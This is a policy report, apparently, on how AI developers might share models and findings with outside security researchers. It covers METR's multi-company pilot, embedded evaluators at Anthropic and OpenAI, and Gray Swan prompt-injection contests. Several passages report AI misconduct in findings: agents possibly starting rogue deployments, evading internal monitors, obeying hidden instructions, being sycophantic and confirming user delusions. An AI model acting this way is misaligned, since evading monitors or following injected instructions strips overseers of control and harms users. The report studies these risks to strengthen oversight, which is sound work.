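If only members receive the findings, a developer gains by joining once at least one other has joined. But the first to join would lose 2 if nobody followed, so all four developers may wait. A contract that takes effect only when at least two developers have signed removes this risk, because a developer that signs alone loses nothing.

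Such a contract could work even if the findings were public, as long as it required all four developers to sign. Each developer would then choose between getting 7 by signing and 0 by refusing, but any one of them could block the project. If the contract required only three signatures, the three signers would net 4 each and the fourth developer would get 9, so each would hope to be the one that didn't sign.

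Real developers are less alike than the ones in this example. As the Gray Swan replay showed, attacks that beat a well-defended model tend to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The best-defended developer may therefore contribute the most useful findings and get the least useful ones in return. If each finding were worth only 1 to that developer, it would receive findings worth 4 in total for its payment of 5, and would refuse to join even if everyone else had. The project would have to charge it less or offer it something else.

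Competitors may also dislike helping each other. Suppose each developer counts a third of every rival's net gain as its own loss. If all four join, each gains 7 but subtracts a third of its rivals' combined 21, which leaves 0, so none has a reason to want the project to exist. But if three developers have already started a members-only project, they net 4 each, and the fourth loses 4 by staying out. It would then join, because joining brings it back to 0, even though it would never have proposed the project.

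### Warning outsiders

A project that is supposed to serve the public can't reasonably share its findings only with members when it discovers a flaw in a nonmember's product. The people who use that product had no say in whether its developer joined, and attackers may find the same flaw. The project would often discover such flaws, because some attacks, such as the "holodeck" template, work on many models.

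Warnings weaken the incentive to join but don't necessarily remove it. In the example, if a warning is worth half as much as the finding, a developer does better by joining once two others have joined, so the contract should require three signatures instead of two. In general, if a warning is worth a share s of the finding and k developers have already joined, staying out is worth 3ks and joining is worth 3k − 2. Joining is then better if s is below 7/9 (about 78%) when three others have joined, or below 1/3 when only one has.

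How much a warning helps a developer outside the project depends on the flaw. If the developer can block an attack with a simple filter rule, one example of the attack may be nearly all it needs. If the weakness comes from training, the example isn't enough, and only members would get the tested repair, the tools and help with retesting. The project should keep those benefits for members but warn all developers at the same time. If members got the warning a month early, other developers' users would be exposed for that month.

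Excluding competitors could also cause legal trouble. The Schiff–Banks bill explicitly doesn't permit boycotts, and a members-only security project that kept out certain rivals might look like one. Opening membership to any developer on the same terms would make it harder to accuse the project of a boycott.

### What the Frontier Model Forum provides

The Forum already works somewhat like the members-only version. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used it to develop guidance and test data on requests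 that could help both defenders and attackers.

This is good evidence that rivals will share some security information, but weaker evidence that the sharing works. The Forum says it helped members improve their models but gives no example of a flaw fixed as a result. Just Security points out that neither the former xAI nor any startup is a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with developers that aren't members. ProMarket mentions separate plans for an AI information sharing and analysis center, which would spread warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors.

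The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, an outside institute managed it until 2025. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received more than $5 million in total. The projects include a University of Illinois study of the cybersecurity risks of AI agents and work by Apollo Research on monitors for deceptive agents.

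The average grant was about $450,000, enough to pay for the $300,000 prompt injection study with some left for staff. But the Forum doesn't mention giving outside researchers access to models in its descriptions of the agreement and the fund. Grantees may have arranged access themselves, or a developer may have helped informally. As far as the public record shows, the Forum supplies information to its members and money to researchers, so a shared project would still have to get the models from each company.

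### Which incentives have evidence behind them

Early private notice of flaws is probably the best thing a shared project can offer developers. Forum members already exchange such information, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after researchers told them about the attack that extracted part of a model. But developers can get private reports without joining, from a bug bounty or a tester they hire. The project has to offer them something those can't, such as news that an attack on a competitor's model also works on theirs.

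There is also good evidence that developers will fund research together. Besides the AI Safety Fund, there is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also support it, according to Cummings (2026). The first round gave £27 million to 60 projects. These sums are small beside the $1 billion in subsidized access that OpenAI has promised to defenders. Money is also easier to give than an unreleased model, so this funding doesn't show that developers will share access.

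Credibility with customers and governments is harder to measure. Developers publicize outside tests, which suggests they see some value in them. But Anthropic reportedly declined a pre-release test by the UK institute in September, so credibility doesn't always outweigh the drawbacks. It is also unclear how many customers would choose a model because its developer had joined a security project. The incentive to join would be stronger if governments demanded outside scrutiny. A House bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* would require independent audits of large frontier developers, and a company might then want to use the project's tests as part of its audit.

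Procurement and insurance terms are the most speculative incentives. A government could prefer to buy from members, or an insurer could charge members' customers less. In the invented example, a developer that joins loses 5 and gains 3 if all findings are public, so any added benefit worth more than 2 would persuade it to join even then. But an insurer would want evidence that members' products cause fewer losses, and a new project would have none. Government buyers could act sooner, because they can require security testing without first proving how much money it saves.

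## What happened when outsiders obtained models from several developers at once?

In February 2026, the evaluation group METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies might escape human control. All four companies gave METR access to their strongest internal models. The pilot is the closest precedent for a shared security project, which would study different questions but need similar access from the same companies.

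### How METR's pilot worked

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning text. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing.

METR assessed the four companies rather than individual models. Its report covers the models they used internally between February 16 and March 16, whether or not they planned to release them. The deadline didn't depend on a product launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments like this are much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than the usual test of one model at its release. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the same is probably true of security.

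The pilot went roughly like this:

1. METR negotiated agreements with the companies, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026).
2. It sent the companies a questionnaire and tested the models they shared.
3. It wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.
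6. It published the report, which runs to more than 300 pages, on May 19.

The companies could comment on the draft, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. But the companies had no right to approve the report or stop its publication. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit its reports for approval.

METR tested the models on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also used incident reports that companies had shared privately and the results of a separate project in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic.

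METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR says it could state this without the caveats its earlier projects needed because its analysis was broad and its access was deep.

### What METR gave up

Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. Of the weaknesses METR acknowledges, this is the most serious for a shared project.

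Suppose ten developers join a security project, two of them turn out to have serious weaknesses, and one of those two withdraws unannounced. Readers then see serious weaknesses at one developer in nine, or 11%, when the real rate was 20%. They can't correct for this because they don't know how many developers started. Even if nobody withdraws, the option to do so gives each company some bargaining power, because a late withdrawal would waste months of the evaluators' work.

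The companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It says nothing else important to those conclusions was missing, but some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

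METR made some of these compromises because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That may be a little too pessimistic, since the companies did give up their veto, but METR would find it hard to do this work if they all stopped cooperating. METR notes on its home page that the companies provide it with access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering.

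METR lost relatively little by avoiding comparisons, because its main question was about the industry as a whole. A security project would lose more, because it needs comparisons to trace the cause of a weakness. It could still make them in private, but then everyone else would have to trust its explanation.

### What METR could ask

Ajeya Cotra, who led the writing of the report, describes other limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had to know what argument it wanted to make about risk before it wrote the questionnaire, and each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. For example, METR could ask whether a model was able to reason in a form that people can't read, and all four companies answered that they did not use such designs. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked strange.

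This would be a serious problem for research on backdoors or poisoned data, where an odd detail of the training process may be the first clue. Researchers could ask about known weaknesses, such as whether a company screens its training data for planted examples, but would have little chance of discovering one nobody had thought of.

The answers also passed through lawyers and communications staff. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information the companies had supplied. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. Security researchers would have the same trouble if they couldn't show a puzzling result to a specialist outside the project until several companies had cleared it.

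Cotra contrasts this with a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let outsiders see everything a company's researchers see and run any experiment those researchers can run, including fine-tuning. The weights would stay protected. Cotra would welcome this but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets. Cotra expects society will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

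### Did the pilot set a precedent?

The companies had no veto in the pilot, but that did not become the rule for METR's other work. Five weeks after the pilot report came out, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. Anthropic redacted heavily in October, although METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

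One part of the pilot carried over to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, for which OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire. Updating answers is presumably much less work than writing new ones, so a second round could take less effort for everyone.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On December 5, its home page listed no second joint report, and there was no public sign that the work had started. It could still be under way, since the first pilot took about three months from start to publication. The home page lists Amazon and the original four companies as past partners in piloting risk assessments, so METR could invite at least one more company.

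In the meantime, METR has worked with individual companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a simpler arrangement in 2025. Each tested the other's public models, and both published their findings at the same time in August. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The companies temporarily gave each other API access with relaxed safety filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

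The tests used simulated situations to check for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

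The jailbreak results were somewhat different. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists o4-mini, o3 and the two Claude models as resistant to jailbreaks, and GPT-4.1 as susceptible. So o4-mini did well on one kind of test and poorly on another. These results may be consistent, since a model can be good at refusing when someone tries to trick it, yet fail to refuse some harmful requests that involve no trick. Testers who ran only one kind of test would have gotten the wrong impression of o4-mini.

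This is a good argument for having outsiders bring their own tests. Rival developers are well qualified to do so because they have experts, computing power and a strong motive to find each other's mistakes. But that motive also makes their results harder to trust. Both companies also know that each is about to publish results on the other's models, which could make them fairer or more lenient.

The exchange covered only public models and lasted a short time. Soon afterward, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in a terms-of-use dispute about OpenAI staff using Claude's coding tools. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but a company that relies on a competitor for access can be drawn into disputes unrelated to the research.

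Direct exchanges also become unwieldy as more companies join. If every developer is to test every other, *n* developers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is ten for five developers and 36 for nine. A shared project that tests everyone needs only one agreement per developer. Each of those agreements may be harder to negotiate, because the project can't offer a developer the chance to test a rival's model in return.

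### The AI Cyber Challenge

Getting several companies to supply models as tools is much easier. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, reports that 42 teams entered and seven advanced from the 2024 semifinal to the final at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2025.

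Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA, so each finalist could spend $150,000 on models from three competing companies. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the three had also given each team $5,000 in credits for the semifinal, and that Microsoft provided cloud credits for that round. The companies also gave technical support.

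The teams spent an average of about $152 per task, so $150,000 would pay for nearly 1,000 tasks. The prompt injection study sketched earlier would cost $60,000 per developer, and a $50,000 credit would cover five sixths of that.

The organizers planted flaws in the software to measure how many the systems found. In the final, the teams found 54 of these, or 77%, and patched 43, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). They had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Every team also found at least one real flaw that nobody had planted.

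DARPA immediately released four of the seven systems from its competition and promised the other three within weeks. The systems are still useful even though stronger models now exist. In 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that open-source tools from the competition were already changing how people look for software flaws, at far lower cost than Anthropic's Mythos.

The developers took little risk, though, because the teams used the models to repair other people's software, which the companies could be proud of, and nobody was trying to show that the models themselves were insecure. The official descriptions mention credits and technical support but not unreleased models, relaxed safeguards or access to model internals. The challenge is therefore good evidence that developers will jointly support research that uses their models, especially when a government agency organizes it, but not much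 evidence that they will support research on the models themselves.

### Public attack competitions

Gray Swan's competitions test the models themselves. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first large one, in which participants competed for money by trying to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. In one, an attacker got an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Other categories included malicious code, misinformation and jailbreaks hidden in images.

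The later contest on indirect prompt injection, with 272,000 attempts on 13 models, was smaller but more carefully controlled. A first wave had four scenarios, and two main waves covered 37 more over two weeks. Participants typed attacks into a web page and saw the agent's response in real time. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, giving each participant a different set of false ones, so that people couldn't target a model with a bad reputation. The default model was also effectively random.

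This design also solved much of the access problem, because participants reached every model through the organizers' website and didn't need their own accounts with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute and several frontier developers sponsored the contest, so participants presumably had permission to attack those developers' models.

The access was narrower than the list of nine developers suggests. The contest included closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon, but the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta were open-weight, so the organizers could have used them without asking the developers. The contest shows that American and Chinese models can be tested together, but it doesn't show that the Chinese developers agreed to take part.

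The models also weren't all tested under the same conditions. To be fair to models that can't reason before they answer, the team switched reasoning off for most of the others, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. So Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted attacks best, ran without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst, ran with it. It isn't clear how this biased the comparison, because reasoning might help a model notice an attack or might give the attack more chances to influence it. Customers who use Opus with reasoning may see a different rate of successful attacks.

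Later rounds are getting closer to real products. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the scenarios now concentrate on actions that are hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Reflection and other frontier developers are sponsoring a three-week bug bounty with large prizes for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. An attack that works on these harnesses is more likely to work against a customer than one that works only in a simplified test.

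### How the cases compare

| Case | Developers | What outsiders could use | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot | 4 | Strongest internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | No company veto over the report, but companies could redact their own non-public information |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | 2 | Public models with relaxed filters | Both companies published findings |
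| AI Cyber Challenge | 3 gave model credits | Credits and technical support | Teams' systems released as open source |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest | 9, of which 5 had closed models | Text attacks through a website | Success rates published for named models, full set of attacks shared only with two government institutes |

Developers seem to accept either deep access or public comparison, but not both. METR had access to the companies' best internal models and avoided comparing them. Gray Swan published attack success rates for each model, but its participants could only attack through a website. Four cases with different purposes can't prove this, and METR might have avoided comparisons even if nobody had asked it to. But the pattern is consistent with the companies' fear of a spoiled launch.

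A shared project could compare released models in public, as Gray Swan does, and test internal models under terms like METR's. If an attack on a released model also worked on its unreleased successor, the project could tell the developer privately, to allow time for a fix, and publish the comparison after the successor came out.

Publishing would help the developers as well as the public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is so hard, socially and legally. Cotra writes that people have tried to set up private exchanges of evidence between companies and found it very difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's members do exchange jailbreaks, so the difficulty may depend on what they share. A company can act on a list of working attacks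 without learning much about how its rival trains models, whereas a useful account of a defense has to explain how to reproduce it.

None of the four cases gave outsiders everything they would need to look for backdoors or build defenses into a model. The public descriptions don't mention anyone reading activations or gradients, or fine-tuning closed models from several companies. METR's pilot also left out xAI and every Chinese developer, so none of these cases is a precedent for getting unreleased models from them.

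## What changes when researchers work inside one company?

In its four-company pilot, METR relied largely on a questionnaire to learn how the companies trained and supervised their models. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within a developer's systems for a set period, often in its offices, and can investigate these practices directly. They may be able to read internal documents, search records of past training runs and ask an engineer about a strange result.

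Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model itself. Someone with API access can measure how often an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, but can't find out whether the company's monitors cover all the agents its own staff use, or how the company responds to an alarm.

Embedding could be especially useful for research on backdoors. Suppose an evaluator knows a trigger that makes a finished model misbehave, and the company has kept 100 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular points during training. The evaluator tries the trigger on the middle checkpoint to see which half of training introduced the behavior, then on the middle of that half, and so on. If the model keeps the behavior once it has learned it, about seven tests would find the 1% of training in which the behavior first appeared, and the search for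 planted examples can start there. A remote tester who has only the final model can't run this search.

In return for inside access, the evaluator has to follow the company's rules. The company usually approves the people, supplies their laptops and has some say in what they publish. It may also be able to see what they are looking for. A remote tester can often keep every transcript, while an embedded one may leave with little more than an approved report.

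### The first short stays

The METR researcher whose work inside Anthropic contributed to the pilot spent about a month there in early 2026. Later, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They had extensive access and looked for ways an agent could evade the system. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several gaps, and OpenAI now monitors more of its training runs and evaluations.

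OpenAI also let people from METR and Redwood examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Their August report revealed more about the scale of the attack and how the agents had behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers called their investigation "brief".

Two people working full-time for three weeks can find real problems if they have a narrow question and good access. A short visit is less suited to finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

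### What non-public evidence can change

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows why it matters who sees the full evidence. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

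Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Suppose a company's public report describes ten incidents, and the monitors caught nine of them. The monitors seem to catch 90% of incidents. If the company withheld five more incidents that the monitors missed, the true figure is nine out of 15, or 60%.

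A company acting in good faith may have the strongest reason to withhold the examples that most weaken its safety claim, because a detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor could help someone else do the same. A shared security project would face this problem constantly, since much of its evidence would be working attacks. It would help readers if the project could at least say, as METR did, which way the withheld evidence had moved its conclusions.

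A company can send such examples to a remote reviewer, but the company then chooses which ones the reviewer sees. An embedded evaluator with broad search rights can look for others. Even that access may not be enough, because METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine the material in private and report their evidence and conclusions.

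The fullest account of the terms comes from a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks, though bank examiners don't need the bank's invitation.

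Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

These are good terms for a security researcher, but they evidently didn't apply to all of METR's work at Anthropic that autumn. Anthropic had much broader redaction rights for the October assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR found it hard to describe some of those redactions without revealing what they concealed. The two projects may have had separate agreements. Researchers on a shared project would have to check that the better terms applied to every report they planned to write.

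Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, sensibly pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### What OpenAI promised and what it offered

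On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Within ten days, OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles give the company time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it.

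The program itself followed on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

| Assessor | What it studies | What it can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers |
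| Goodfire, an interpretability company | How to monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, analyzed on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts, safety documents |

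(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.)

Goodfire's part is perhaps the most interesting for a shared security project, because its researchers will analyze model internals, which a search for backdoors requires. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is a sign of independence, but it is still awkward for a firm to assess a company that might want to buy it.

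Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI has to approve each of them and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

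Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would be a serious restriction for security research, because an evaluator who found that an internal model obeyed instructions hidden in web pages could tell OpenAI and the committee, which gets the unredacted report, but couldn't warn anyone else. Transluce may ask for more access as it goes, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Any shared project should copy this rule.

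### Was this employee-like access?

OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

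Even Apollo can't talk freely with OpenAI's employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, suppose an engineer mentioned that a filter on training data was switched off for a month. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo couldn't report it, but could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

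Some of these rules are reasonable. Engineers can be wrong, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark its employees make. Slack also contains release dates, customer names and other secrets that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI has especially good reason to protect these from METR, which also has a team inside Anthropic. But someone who can't read Slack will miss the engineer's complaint about the filter unless it was also recorded in a document.

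OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. OpenAI says it is honoring the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The program plausibly does that, but Altman had promised more.

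One problem with the term "employee-like" is that it could refer to any employee. A salesperson, for example, may see less of a training run than Apollo will. Anthropic's version is easier to check because the comparison is specifically with the company's own risk-assessment teams.

### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the program, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two organizations were still talking. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*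 (Faisal, 2026).

Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. It also reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

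The claims that Apollo is supposed to examine suggest that the worry is justified. There are four:

- training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the developers' control;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Data from one part of one model's training could support the first claim for that part, but it would reveal almost nothing about what OpenAI's models have done during internal use. Chen's phrase "initial access" allows for more access later, and the two sides hadn't finished negotiating by December 5.

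In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo Research had also insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Without that right, people might have learned of the dispute only from the final report, or not at all.

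### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, before the program began, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company hasn't disclosed exactly what the researchers did.

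The former employees give a different account. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, and only verbally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Balesni said that in an exit call, OpenAI complained about too much talk with outside safety groups and implied that Balesni had leaked company secrets, which Balesni denies. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was Wang's access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT department hadn't acted on a request to remove it.

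In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news outlet. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and nobody outside can judge the accusations without details. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't make public. Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR, but the company's remark that the violations "went beyond" the work with an outside group suggests that this work was at least part of the case. OpenAI included METR in the November program, so one of the fears did not come true. The access is narrower than Altman had promised, but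 there is no evidence that the dismissals are the reason.

Embedding may work less well whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing the job has good reason to say little to an evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved employees is annoying for evaluators, but it could help here because a company can't easily treat an approved conversation as a leak. Anthropic encourages employees to talk, which probably produces more information as long as they trust the company not to punish them for it later.

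### Can embedding cover every developer?

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. The same effort at five developers would take ten person-years and cost $3 million, assuming $300,000 per person-year. That is less than the AI Safety Fund gave to its 11 projects.

Time is a bigger problem. A team of six that spent four months at each of five developers would need 20 months for one round, and by then the first developer would have replaced the models the team had studied. The project could instead keep six people at each developer all the time, but that would take 30 people.

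The project would need more researchers if they had to wait before moving to a competitor. OpenAI's protocols include a cool-off period, and other companies might want one too. If everyone had to wait six months after each four-month stay, each person could be embedded for only four months in every ten, and the project would need 75 people to fill the 30 places. There may not be 75 people who can do the work and whom every company would approve. The project could avoid the waiting by leaving people at one company for years, but they might gradually come to see things the company's way.

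Confidentiality agreements pose the harder problem for a shared project, because they would probably keep its embedded teams from sharing findings with each other. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and may face this problem.

If the companies agreed, the teams could still run the same tests on their hosts' models and share only the results. Transluce can already use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI.

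Embedding also depends on each company's consent, and the best-documented programs so far are at Anthropic and OpenAI. If only these two accept embedded evaluators, the project will understand their models far better than anyone else's. Evaluators with deeper access usually find more flaws, so a table of known weaknesses by developer would make the most open companies look worse. The project would have to guard against this. It could reduce the unfairness by comparing developers only on tests it had run on all their models with the same access, and by reporting embedded researchers' findings separately.

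## How can governments open or block access?

Governments can block access even when a developer is willing to grant it. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, and in September the White House reportedly asked developers to let US agencies examine new models before giving British testers access. Governments can also help researchers get access, through voluntary agreements or by law.

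### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

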